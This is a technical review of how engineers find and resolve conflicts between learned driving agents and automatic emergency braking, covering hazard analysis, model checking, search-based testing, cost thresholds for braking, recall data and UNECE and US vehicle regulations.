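Placke's 2014 MIT thesis, *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems*, reports that the first use of the approach found conflicts between three driver-assistance systems that would have kept them from working together on the road. This is good evidence that analysis on paper can find real design problems early. In *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*, Sharma, Flores and colleagues applied STPA to AEB in a highly automated car, which is closer to the case of a driving agent.

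The results depend heavily on the analysts, and two teams can produce different lists for the same car. Qi and colleagues found ChatGPT too unreliable to do the analysis alone, but concluded that experts who worked closely with it might do better than experts by themselves. Language models have improved a lot since 2023, so the finding about unreliability may well be out of date.

Finding a conflict on paper doesn't ensure a good remedy. Before the Tempe crash, Uber and Volvo had identified that neither system's brake commands took priority over the other's, and they responded by switching off the car's automatic emergency braking.

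### Searching every state

A *model checker* is a program that explores every state that a simplified model of the software can reach, looking for one that breaks a stated rule. If it finds one, it prints the sequence of steps that led there, called a *counterexample*. To use a model checker on car features, engineers first have to define a contradictory command precisely enough for a program to recognise it. Juarez-Dominguez and colleagues did this in terms of *actuators*, the devices that carry out commands, such as the brakes and throttle:

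| | At the same moment | A short time apart |
|---|---|---|
| Same actuator | Two features request clearly different amounts of braking | A feature requests a clearly different amount of braking from the last request |
| Opposing actuators | One feature requests braking and another requests throttle | One feature requests throttle soon after another requested braking |

For two simultaneous requests to the same actuator, X₁ and X₂, the checker looks for a reachable state in which

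|X₁ − X₂| > threshold

In the running example, the agent requests no braking and AEB requests 7.1 m/s², so a threshold of 3 m/s² would flag a conflict. If the agent were already braking at 5 m/s², the difference would be 2.1 m/s² and the checker would not flag one. Experts have to choose the thresholds. The delayed cases matter for chattering, because the two requests in chattering never occur at the same time.

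Juarez Dominguez then applied model checking to seven features that were designed for the thesis and were similar in type and complexity to industrial ones. An ordinary model checker stops at its first counterexample. A tool called Alfie groups that counterexample with similar ones, makes the checker ignore the whole group, and reruns it until no new counterexamples appear. Eight of the 49 checks on pairs of features found a conflict.

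One of those pairs closely resembles a simple agent and AEB. Cruise control operated the throttle, collision avoidance operated the brakes, and together they could reach about 117 billion states. The checker found that cruise control could request strong acceleration while collision avoidance was braking hard. The number of separate conflicts depended on how finely Alfie distinguished them:

| What makes two conflicts different | Conflicts found | Time taken |
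|---|---|---|
| The state in which they end | 3 | 5 minutes |
| The last step before the conflict | 4 | 9 minutes |
| The whole sequence of steps | At least 15 | 231 hours |

The three conflicts in the top row differed only in whether cruise control's speed setting was rising, constant or falling, so the designers learned the essential fact from five minutes of computing. Trying to list every route into the conflict took almost ten days, and the list was still incomplete because the checker sometimes ran out of its 32 GB of memory.

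Juarez Dominguez gives a reason for designers to want more than the five-minute answer. Suppose the checker first reports a conflict in which collision avoidance requests hard braking while another feature, which pulls over for ambulances, requests soft braking. Giving collision avoidance priority appears to solve the problem, but the checker then finds a second conflict in which the pull-over feature requests the harder braking.

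The search is exhaustive only for the model. The checker lets the sensor inputs change freely, so some of the sequences it reports may be impossible on a real road. The thesis's models also leave out the features' failure modes, such as how they behave when a sensor is faulty.

The other limit is the size of the software. *Detecting Feature-Interaction Symptoms in Automotive Software Using Lightweight Analysis* notes that car software can exceed 100 million lines of code and that methods based on analysing its behaviour are unlikely to work at that scale. It proposes scanning the source code for patterns that often accompany feature interactions and giving engineers a list of warnings to investigate. This approach can examine a whole car's software, but it doesn't offer the same guarantee.

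### Searching with a simulator

Whether a conflict causes a crash depends on speeds, distances, weather and what other people do. A simulator can include all of these, but it can't run every possible combination of them. *Search-based testing* uses the result of each simulation to choose the next, so that the simulated situations get steadily closer to ones where the car fails.

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues used this method on two versions of an industrial self-driving system from the company IEE (*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, 2018). Each version had four features: adaptive cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection, and AEB for everything other than pedestrians. An integration component acted as the arbiter.

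Once the danger had passed, both this AEB and pedestrian protection accelerated the car back to its earlier speed. They could therefore cause conflicts by speeding up as well as by slowing down.

Each test placed the car behind another one, with a pedestrian about to cross and a traffic sign ahead. The search program, called FITEST, could change the starting positions and speeds, the pedestrian's direction, the position of the sign and the thickness of the fog. It scored each simulated run on three things:

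- how close the run came to using a branch of the arbitration code that no test had yet reached
- how close the car came to breaking a safety requirement, such as avoiding pedestrians
- how close the arbiter came to overriding a feature in a way that could make the car unsafe

FITEST kept the most promising tests, combined and altered them, and ran the new ones. For example, if the car stopped 4 m from the pedestrian in one run and 1 m away in another, the second run would be the better starting point. The score for unsafe overriding directed the search towards conflicts between features. Without it, the search might have mostly found crashes caused by one bad feature.

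IEE's engineers had already written rules to resolve the interactions they knew about. FITEST still found an average of 5.9 failures in one version and 7.2 in the other, more than twice as many as searches guided only by code coverage or only by closeness to failure. The engineers confirmed that these were real faults they hadn't known about. That confirmation is the most convincing part of the study, because it shows that engineers who were looking for conflicts had missed several. But a search like this can't show that no conflicts remain.

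### Repairing the priority rules

Once a search has found a failure, someone has to correct the arbiter. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, automated this step for two industrial systems with the same four features. The arbiter in each was an ordered list of rules. A simplified version includes these:

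1. If a collision is near and a detected pedestrian is close, pedestrian protection takes control.
2. If a collision is near and the detected object is not a pedestrian, AEB takes control.
3. If the car ahead is going faster, cruise control takes control.
4. If the car is above the speed limit and near a sign, traffic-sign recognition takes control.

The order can be wrong. Here cruise control comes before traffic-sign recognition, so the car can follow a speeding driver past the limit.

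A condition can also be wrong even when each rule looks reasonable by itself. Suppose the pedestrian rule requires both a time to collision below 1.4 s and a distance below 20 m. At 20 m/s, the time to collision reaches 1.4 s when the pedestrian is 28 m away, but pedestrian protection doesn't activate until the distance is 20 m. AEB can't act in the meantime because its rule excludes pedestrians, and cruise control may accelerate. At 20 m, the car needs to brake at 10 m/s² to stop in time, which is more than most roads allow.

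The repair program, ARIEL, changes the conditions and order of the rules, reruns the tests in simulation, and saves partial improvements. It fixes the most serious failures first, such as a high-speed collision with a pedestrian before a low-speed one. It repaired one system in five hours on average and the other in eleven. Two standard alternatives, random search and genetic programming, succeeded in at most 12 of 20 runs, and sometimes in none. Engineers who reviewed the repairs could understand them and said they couldn't have produced them from their own expertise alone.

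A successful repair means only that the new rules pass the tests in the set. If no test includes a pedestrian between 20 and 28 m away, ARIEL may not correct a gap in the rules at those distances.

### When one function is a learned agent

Engineers can read the rules of an ordinary cruise control to see when it will accelerate, but they can't do that with a large neural network. This limitation affects the three methods differently.

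System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) needs only a list of the commands that each system can send, so most of it still works when a neural network is driving. The fourth step, finding the causes of unsafe commands, is harder because analysts often can't explain why a network would keep its speed while approaching a stopped car.

Using a learned agent hampers model checking most, because a driving network has too many states and transitions to explore. An engineer could replace the agent in the model with a component that may send any command at any time. If the car stayed safe even then, it would be safe with every future version of the agent, which is the guarantee the Simplex architecture is meant to provide. But this method is poor at finding particular conflicts, because the checker would report one in almost every state in which AEB brakes.

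Search-based testing transfers best to a learned agent because it needs only the agent's outputs and a simulator that can supply realistic sensor data. The code-coverage score still applies, because it measures coverage of the arbiter's code, not the agent's. The main problem is time, because simulating camera and lidar data is slow and the company has to test every retrained version.

### Choosing tests by forecasting near misses

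Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, reduce that cost by reusing simulations in which nothing went wrong. Their program, Foresee, works as follows:

1. Record a simulated drive that ends without a collision.
2. Use the speeds, positions and directions of nearby road users to forecast where a small change could have led to a crash.
3. Rank these near misses by risk and cut out the few seconds around each.
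4. Make four altered versions of each clip, for example by changing the nearest vehicle's steering or replacing it with a faster model.
5. Run the clips and report any collisions.

They tested two learned agents, InterFuser and TransFuser, in the CARLA simulator. For comparison, they chose clips at random and with SelfOracle, a program that looks for unusual camera images. The table gives the average number of collisions found with ten-second clips and up to four near misses per drive.

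| Agent | Random clips | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 32.7 | 65.0 | 93.7 |
| TransFuser | 20.7 | 23.3 | 28.3 |

Foresee was clearly better with InterFuser, but its advantage with TransFuser was too small to be convincing. An exhaustive search, which altered InterFuser's drives at each second, found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours. Foresee found 40% as many in 6.4 hours. A company could run Foresee overnight on each new version of its agent, though it would miss more than half of the collisions an exhaustive search could find.

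Foresee also found 30 collisions involving Apollo, a driving system made of separate modules, and many of these came from feature interactions inside the agent. When another vehicle moved into Apollo's lane, the planning module planned a sharp swerve. The car wobbled as the control module followed that plan, and the wobble could grow until the car left its lane and hit a wall or a pole. These crashes didn't happen in normal driving.

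The main limitation for finding conflicts with AEB is that Naziri and Stocco counted only collisions. InterFuser would pass even if its built-in safety controller, which limits its final commands, overrode the agent at every junction, as long as the controller prevented every crash. Engineers could adapt the method by treating a near-override as a near miss. In the running example, AEB triggers when the time to collision falls to 1.4 s, so a drive in which it fell to 1.6 s came close to triggering AEB, and a slightly slower car ahead might have done so.

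Such a search would need to check more than one warning sign, because Naziri and Stocco found that failures rarely came from a single extreme value. In one type of scenario, altered clips ended in collisions even though the time to collision in the original drive was above 30 s.

There is little direct evidence on how well a search can find clashes between a learned driving agent and automatic emergency braking. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues searched for clashes between features, but didn't test a learned agent. Naziri and Stocco tested learned agents, and Hiratsuka and colleagues tested one with emergency braking, but neither group searched for clashes. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) does search for interactions, but between separate automated cars.

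When a joint test ends in a crash, engineers also have to work out which system's decision caused it. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt et al., 2024) automated this for Apollo by analysing the messages between its modules. In tests with deliberately introduced faults, it correctly identified the cause in 96% of accidents due to prediction errors and 86% of those due to planning errors. The method wouldn't transfer easily to a single end-to-end network, which has no such messages. A car with a separate AEB system could at least record both systems' commands and the arbiter's choice.

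Frequent retraining weakens all of these results. Juarez-Dominguez and colleagues considered analysis before release reasonable partly because a car's features were fixed by the time it was sold. A retrained agent may begin its lane changes half a second later than the old one, which at 20 m/s puts the car 10 m closer to the obstacle and could trigger AEB in a manoeuvre where it never triggered before. Rerunning every test that once exposed a conflict would catch old faults that return, but the company also has to repeat the search to catch new ones.

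## Which system is wrong more often, and at what cost?

Testing before release can reduce conflicts but can't show that none remain, so a car still needs a rule for when AEB requests hard braking and the driving agent doesn't. The best rule depends on how often each system is wrong and how much harm each kind of error causes. A missed activation can kill someone, while most false activations only startle people, so it can make sense to give AEB priority even if it is wrong in most disagreements.

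### How likely a crash must be

Let p be the probability that a crash is coming if AEB does not brake. C_false is the cost of a needless intervention, and C_miss is the harm that a missing intervention would have prevented. Braking is the better choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a needless intervention, the system should brake once the probability of a collision reaches 1/101, or about 1%. About 99 in 100 interventions made at that threshold would be needless, but braking would still be the right choice each time.

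The threshold changes with speed and with the traffic behind. Suppose a needless emergency stop on an empty road does 1 unit of harm, hitting a stopped car at 20 m/s does 100, and crash harm grows with the square of the impact speed, as kinetic energy does. As in the running example, AEB triggers at a time to collision of 1.4 s and brakes at 7.1 m/s². That prevents the crash at 10 or 20 m/s. At 30 m/s it removes about two-thirds of the kinetic energy before impact, which prevents about 150 of the 225 units of harm.

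If another car is following one second behind, as in the earlier rear-end example, and its driver takes 1.5 s to react, a needless stop again causes a crash. The closing speed is about 11 m/s, or about 8 m/s when the cars are travelling at only 10 m/s.

| Speed | Harm AEB prevents | Cost of a needless stop with a car close behind | Threshold, empty road | Threshold, car close behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
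| 10 m/s | 25 | 19 | 3.8% | 43% |
| 20 m/s | 100 | 31 | 1.0% | 24% |
| 30 m/s | 150 | 31 | 0.7% | 17% |

The costs are invented, so only the pattern matters. Higher speed lowers the threshold, because a missed crash is so much worse. Close traffic raises it far more. (The rear-end crash doesn't reduce the benefit of justified braking, because the driver behind would probably have hit the wreck anyway.)

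The last column assumes that every needless stop continues to a standstill. If only one in ten lasts long enough to cause a rear-end crash, a needless stop at 20 m/s counts for about 4 units and the threshold is about 4%, still four times the figure for an empty road. AEB sensors usually face forward, so AEB by itself can't adjust the threshold for traffic behind the car, but an arbiter with access to the agent's rear view could.

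### Missed activations on a test track

Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash assumed perfect sensors, but the track tests that Cellina and colleagues ran in March 2026 for the European Commission's research centre used real ones. A run counted as a failure if the car did not stop by itself and the driver had to swerve at the last safe moment to avoid the dummy car. In some of these runs, AEB might have braked a little later and reduced the impact speed if the driver had not swerved.

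AEB typically sounded its warning about 1 s before it began to brake. Adaptive cruise control started braking earlier and more gently, and exceeded 5 m/s² only when the time to collision had fallen to about 1 s. The car had probably slowed a lot by then, because stopping from 20 m/s with 1 s left would require braking at 10 m/s².

| Speed | AEB | Adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 km/h | Stopped every time | Not tested |
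| 40 to 60 km/h | Less reliable | Stopped almost every time |
| 60 to 80 km/h | A couple of successful stops | Stopped almost every time |
| Above 80 km/h | Not tested | Somewhat less reliable |

These results come from only 23 runs with AEB and 26 with cruise control. The researchers pooled the two cars, so one of them may account for most of the failures. To estimate the effect of speed, they analysed 20 AEB runs at up to 70 km/h. Sixteen succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The estimated odds of failure rose by 3.9% for each extra km/h, but the uncertainty ranged from a 6% fall to a 15% rise, so the tests can't establish how much speed matters.

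Failure was more clearly linked to an unsteady approach. Cellina and colleagues measured how much the car's speed varied between 100 m and 20 m from the dummy. The standard deviation was 2.8% of the average speed in seven successful runs and 16.3% in five failures. They suspect that AEB classified the variation as driver intervention.

The unsteady speed may be partly a result of AEB's failure rather than its cause. At 50 km/h, 16.3% is about 8 km/h, which is a lot for a test driver trying to hold a steady speed. At 60 km/h the car covers the last 20 m in 1.2 s, so the measurement may include drivers slowing down as they prepared to swerve.

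A person's steering may also suppress AEB, and a driving agent's steering might do the same, though these tests included no learned agent. The association with unsteady speed did not appear when cruise control held the speed, so an agent that drives smoothly might avoid at least that problem.

Cruise control did better than AEB in these tests, but every run had a real obstacle straight ahead, so a system that braked for everything would have scored 100%. The result therefore doesn't show that driving agents in general have better judgement. Cellina and colleagues estimated the injury risk from missed activations by multiplying the chance that AEB fails at a given speed by the chance of injury in a crash at that speed. Estimating the harm from false activations requires data from cars on the road.

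### Needless braking by AEB

Most of the public evidence comes from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, which can investigate defects and demand recalls. (The NTSB can only recommend changes.)

In October 2021 a fault in new driving software caused false emergency braking in Teslas. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the company had sent the software to cars in the early-access programme for its driving agent, Full Self-Driving (Beta). When a car came out of a standby mode, two of its onboard chips could stop communicating. The neural networks that process the camera images then ran less consistently and could produce negative velocities for other vehicles.

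A brief error of this kind can trigger AEB. Suppose the agent's car is 40 m behind another, with both travelling at 20 m/s. The gap isn't closing, so there is no danger. If the network briefly estimates that the car ahead is moving backwards at 10 m/s, the apparent closing speed is 30 m/s and the time to collision is 1.3 s, so the AEB system in the running example would brake hard.

The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla received 39 customer reports and was not aware of any crashes or injuries. Within hours, it cancelled the update where it could, restored older software on some cars, and switched off AEB and collision warnings on others. It began sending out a corrected version two days after the faulty one. Leaving some cars without AEB in the meantime is reasonable only if false activations are frequent enough.

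The fault also weakens the assumption that AEB and the agent fail independently. An update for people testing the agent disrupted networks that AEB relied on, which made AEB malfunction.

The Honda investigations are much larger, and the cause is less clear. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) opened the first, into an estimated 1,732,000 Accords and CR-Vs, after 278 complaints and six alleged crashes. In April 2024 NHTSA widened it to about 3 million vehicles and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the step it must take before it can demand a recall. Carrier Management (2024) reports 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. The complaint total probably includes reports made to Honda, because NHTSA itself received only 1,294.

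Honda suggested to the agency that some customers had misunderstood the system's limits. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal.

In July 2026 Honda offered a software update for 2018–20 Accords and most 2017–19 CR-Vs. The first version of its dealer bulletin, *2018–20 Accord/2017–19 CR-V CMBS Software Update* (2026), attributed unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues." A week later Honda (2026) replaced that explanation with a statement that the update would "enhance driver experience" by changing when and how much the car slows. The revised bulletin also lists adaptive cruise control and lane-departure braking among the updated functions, so some of the braking that owners blamed on AEB may have come from those systems.

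A separate NHTSA investigation covers 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports. The agency had 475 reports, three of which alleged a crash, when it upgraded the investigation in January 2025, according to its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025).

Honda also defended its system before a US jury, arguing that a perfect system is impossible and that an imperfect one is not necessarily defective, according to the Miami Herald. The expected-cost rule supports that argument in principle, since a system with no false activations would probably miss too many crashes. But some of the owners who sued said they had stopped driving their cars. An owner can also switch AEB off, and the harm from false activations then includes every later crash that AEB would have prevented.

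### Needless braking by the driving agent

Driving agents brake needlessly too. The largest investigation of unexpected braking in Teslas covered cars whose drivers had engaged adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes the alleged fault as "separate and distinct" from AEB.

The investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, and about 25,900 of them had at least one report. In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed over one to three seconds, with nothing ahead in its lane. Those figures imply decelerations from 1.5 m/s², which is ordinary braking, to almost 9 m/s², which is an emergency stop. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Some of the data were consistent with a link to Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

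Tesla released software updates in early 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency found no collisions and closed the investigation in June 2026 without requiring any action, but said it had not ruled out a defect.

Zoox's fleet was far smaller, but its needless braking contributed to crashes. Zoox describes two, four days apart in April 2024, both in test cars with a safety driver. In Las Vegas, the agent braked too hard for a cyclist beside the car as a motorcyclist accelerated to overtake, and the motorcycle hit the car from behind. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly from behind. The agent wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into the car.

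NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions, three of which involved injuries, partly to the agent's hard braking. Zoox updated the software during 2024 and recalled all 258 vehicles in March 2025. The company had maintained that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the harm was minor. The recall documents do not specify whether the main planner or Zoox's independent collision checker commanded the braking.

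Stopping can also leave the car in a dangerous place. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by a former NHTSA safety adviser, describes a Cruise robotaxi that began a left turn it could have completed in June 2022. Halfway through, it wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn and stopped in the middle of the junction. The oncoming car hit it, injuring passengers in both cars.

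| Case | System that braked | Vehicles | Reports | Crashes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla recall, 2021 | AEB | 11,728 | 39 | None known | Software update within days |
| Honda Accord and CR-V | Mainly AEB | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 alleged | Software update for some models, July 2026 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | AEB | 295,125 | 475 | 3 alleged | None by January 2025 |
| Tesla investigation, 2022–26 | Driving agent | 695,000 | About 25,900 | None found | Software updates, no recall |
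| Zoox recall, 2025 | Driving agent | 258 | Not comparable | 4 | Software update |

Reports about Tesla's agent involved about 3.7% of the Teslas, while reports about Honda's AEB involved roughly 0.1% of the Accords and CR-Vs. But about 16 in every 1,000 Honda reports alleged a crash, and the agency could not identify any crash resulting from the Tesla incidents. A likely reason is that the agent usually slowed the car less abruptly, which gave drivers behind more time to respond.

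These figures can't give a rate of errors per mile. They omit unreported events, and complaints about Teslas rose after recalls and press coverage. Owners also differ in how readily they complain. The gap in crashes per report is too large for reporting habits alone to explain, but it comes from different cars on different roads.

Giving AEB priority would not have prevented the needless braking by Tesla's or Zoox's agent, because AEB can add braking but normally can't cancel braking the agent has requested. A car needs an arbiter or a better agent to correct that kind of error.

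### How often learned agents crash

If an agent rarely crashes, a request from AEB to override it is less likely to be justified. The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. They had 0.71 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.91 for human drivers on similar streets. Crashes with serious injuries were 94% less common.

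A September update extended Waymo's record to 271 million miles. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. IIHS compared about 50 million miles of Waymo's driving with human driving and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

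How much safer Waymo's cars appear depends heavily on the method. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the IIHS found crash rates 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three, at 90%. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception in the IIHS study, while Waymo reports 79% fewer injury crashes there.

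There are several reasons for such differences, and they are also reasons not to rank one company's agent against another's by crash rate:

- **Roads.** Waymo's estimate for human drivers is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.42 in Los Angeles. An agent with exactly one per million in both cities would appear 86% better than people in one and 59% better in the other. Waymo's comparison also leaves out motorways, where many of the complaints about Teslas arose.
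- **Reporting.** Operators of automated cars must report even minor contact, but people often don't report a crash to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to allow for them. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would be about 73%.
- **Small numbers.** Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Austin. Over the 15.8 million miles it had driven there, human drivers would have had about 2.7. A fleet no better than people would have had none about 7% of the time.

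Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, also cautions that crash data for automated cars are much harder to sort through than human drivers' data. This is a good reason to doubt the exact percentages, but the company's analysis and the IIHS study both found large reductions, so it casts little doubt on the finding that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes.

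Rear-end crashes are the most relevant to needless braking. The 2023 IEEE Spectrum essay put the rate of these crashes for self-driving cars at roughly twice the human rate. Waymo's recent figures are much better, with 73 rear-end injury crashes where human drivers would have had 139. But this was the smallest improvement of any crash type for which Waymo reports a significant difference in injuries. Rear-end crashes made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human ones.

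Some of those 73 crashes may have followed needless braking. A simpler explanation is that a careful agent can avoid hitting the car in front but can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. Waymo's totals count crashes regardless of fault and don't separate those that followed needless braking from those caused by inattentive drivers.

The totals also measure the whole car, including any separate safety layer. That layer may have prevented some crashes, so a low crash rate doesn't show that the agent would drive safely without it.

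### What a safer agent requires of AEB

If a missed activation does 100 times as much harm as a false one, automatic emergency braking (AEB) does more good than harm as long as it has fewer than 100 false activations for each crash it prevents. AEB has fewer crashes to prevent when the driver is better, so the tolerable number of false activations per mile is lower.

Suppose AEB could prevent one in ten of the injury crashes in Waymo's comparison. With human drivers, it would prevent one crash every 2.6 million miles, and its harm would equal its benefit at one false activation every 26,000 miles. With an agent that has Waymo's record, it would prevent one crash every 14 million miles, and its harm would equal its benefit at one false activation every 140,000 miles. An AEB system that braked needlessly once every 50,000 miles would therefore make human drivers safer but do more harm than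 good in the robotaxi.

The one-in-ten share is invented, and it is probably too high for the robotaxi, because AEB can't prevent other drivers from rear-ending it. With traffic close behind, the requirement would be even stricter. The calculation also relies on a long record from an agent that hasn't changed. Uber's agent had no such record in 2018, and a company that has just retrained its agent can't assume that the old crash rate still applies.

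Carmakers could measure the missing quantities by recording every disagreement between the two systems and checking afterwards whether there was an obstacle. Those records would give p for each kind of scene and the number of false activations per mile, which neither complaint files nor crash totals contain.

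## What vehicle regulations require when both systems can brake

Regulations limit how carmakers can balance AEB's errors against the agent's. They partly determine whether AEB may be off while software drives, which system's command must take priority, and who has to show that the two are safe together.

Many countries, including those of the European Union, use regulations from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In these countries, an official authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS).

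| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 152 | AEB in cars and vans | In force since January 2020 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping, with software in primary control | In force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Continuous steering and speed assistance for a responsible driver | In force since September 2024 |
| FMVSS 127 | AEB in US light vehicles | Compliance due from September 2029, with a proposed delay to 2031 |
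| FMVSS 135 | Brakes in US light vehicles | In force, with changes proposed in June 2026 for cars without pedals |

### How well AEB must perform

According to Cellina and colleagues, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152* requires AEB to avoid a collision at up to 40 km/h and make one less severe at up to 60 km/h. The car in the running example is travelling at 72 km/h, which is above both thresholds. Approval doesn't guarantee success at lower speeds either, since a few of the AEB failures that Cellina and colleagues saw on their test track occurred within the regulation's limits.

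A UN working group is preparing a stricter version and plans for it to take effect in September 2028, followed by a transition of two to three years. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that the group met in Tokyo in November 2026 and agreed that night tests with pedestrians were a priority.

FMVSS 127 is much more demanding. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a car to stop without touching a stationary car from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h, even if the driver never brakes. In tests from 70 to 100 km/h, the driver also brakes one second after the warning.

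This would force the AEB system in the running example to trigger earlier to pass reliably. With a brake delay of 0.4 s, triggering at 28 m requires a deceleration of 10 m/s², about the most the test surface allows. But an earlier trigger is more likely to interrupt an agent that is about to change lanes.

The standard also limits needless braking. In its false-activation tests, AEB must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration to any manual braking. One of these tests uses a steel plate like those that cover roadworks. A vehicle could pass these tests and still brake needlessly for a car parked beyond a bend.

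Carmakers do not have to comply with FMVSS 127 yet. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024 and that an industry group challenged it in court in January 2025. The case had been on hold for more than a year by April 2026. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) amended the standard to clarify the warning signals and correct a pedestrian test, but left the main requirements in place.

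On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA finalizes the change.

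### Whether AEB may be off while software drives

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires a car with supervised driver assistance to also have automatic emergency braking (AEB) that meets the UN requirements. While the assistance is active, it must not "deactivate or suppress" AEB's braking. A production system that switched off AEB whenever the driver turned the assistance on, as Uber's test cars did in 2018, would break this rule. The assistance may suppress emergency steering, however, if the rules for that steering function allow it.

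The ban protects "activated" emergency systems, which could mean any AEB system that is switched on, or only one that has already started to intervene. The first reading fits the ban's purpose better, because under the second an agent could disable AEB just before it was needed.

The ban also matters when an agent suppresses AEB by accident. The Indian standard based on Regulation 152 lets a driver interrupt AEB by steering, and AEB could treat the agent's swerve as the driver's. To comply with Regulation 171, a maker should make sure AEB can tell the two apart.

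Other safeguards also rely on a person making a choice. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) describes a proposal for cars in which switching off stability control also switches off AEB, which would require the driver to take at least two deliberate actions. This protects against accidental button presses, but it would achieve little if software could send the same commands.

No US AEB standard currently prevents a carmaker from switching off AEB while its agent drives. Once FMVSS 127 applies, carmakers may not provide a control that puts AEB into a mode that fails the standard. Tesla's current setting, which lets a driver disable AEB for one drive, would then generally be illegal on new cars.

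But the standard makes an exception that lets AEB switch off "when another vehicle system is activated that will have a negative ancillary impact" on it, a phrase the standard doesn't define. A driving agent whose radars interfered with AEB's, as Uber and Volvo feared in 2018, seems to fit. An agent whose braking decisions merely differed from AEB's fits less well, because "ancillary" suggests a side effect. If AEB did switch off under this exception, the car would have to tell the operator that AEB no longer met the standard, and AEB would normally have to come back on the next time the car started.

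Rules for new cars do not fully cover equipment that owners add later, such as openpilot. US federal law bars manufacturers, dealers and repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment that a carmaker installed to meet a safety standard, but it doesn't stop owners from disabling it in their own cars. It is less clear how the ban would apply to a company whose software lets the owner disable AEB. Until FMVSS 127 takes effect, no US standard requires AEB.

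### Which command must prevail

Regulation 171 doesn't rank every pair of commands, but its ban on suppressing AEB rules out some ways of choosing between them. This table applies a plain reading of that clause to the main designs:

| How the car chooses | Compatible with the ban? |
|---|---|
| Follow the harder braking request | Yes |
| AEB always overrides the agent | Yes |
| The agent always overrides AEB | No |
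| An arbiter may reject AEB's request | Apparently not |
| AEB uses the agent's planned path when deciding whether to brake | Probably, because AEB still makes the decision |

The last two designs can produce the same behaviour. On the bend with a car stopped on the shoulder, an arbiter could cancel AEB's braking, or AEB could receive the agent's planned curve and never request braking. The second design is easier to defend under Regulation 171, although a wrong path from the agent could then cause AEB to respond incorrectly.

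A rule that always gives AEB priority can comply with the ban on suppressing AEB and still be a bad rule, because it applies AEB's request even when the agent requests harder braking. Another provision of Regulation 171 discourages this by requiring the driver-assistance system to "aim to" avoid a collision it detects or make it less severe. The regulation uses "aim to" for duties that a system may not always be able to fulfil, but the ban on suppressing AEB has no such allowance.

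The regulation also requires manufacturers to prevent driver assistance from switching rapidly between active and stand-by modes. This doesn't fully rule out chattering, because an agent can stay active throughout while AEB repeatedly slows the car and releases the brakes.

The protection given to AEB guarantees less at higher speeds. At 72 km/h, a car can meet Regulation 171 by leaving its AEB free to brake, but Regulation 152's thresholds set no minimum performance for the AEB at that speed.

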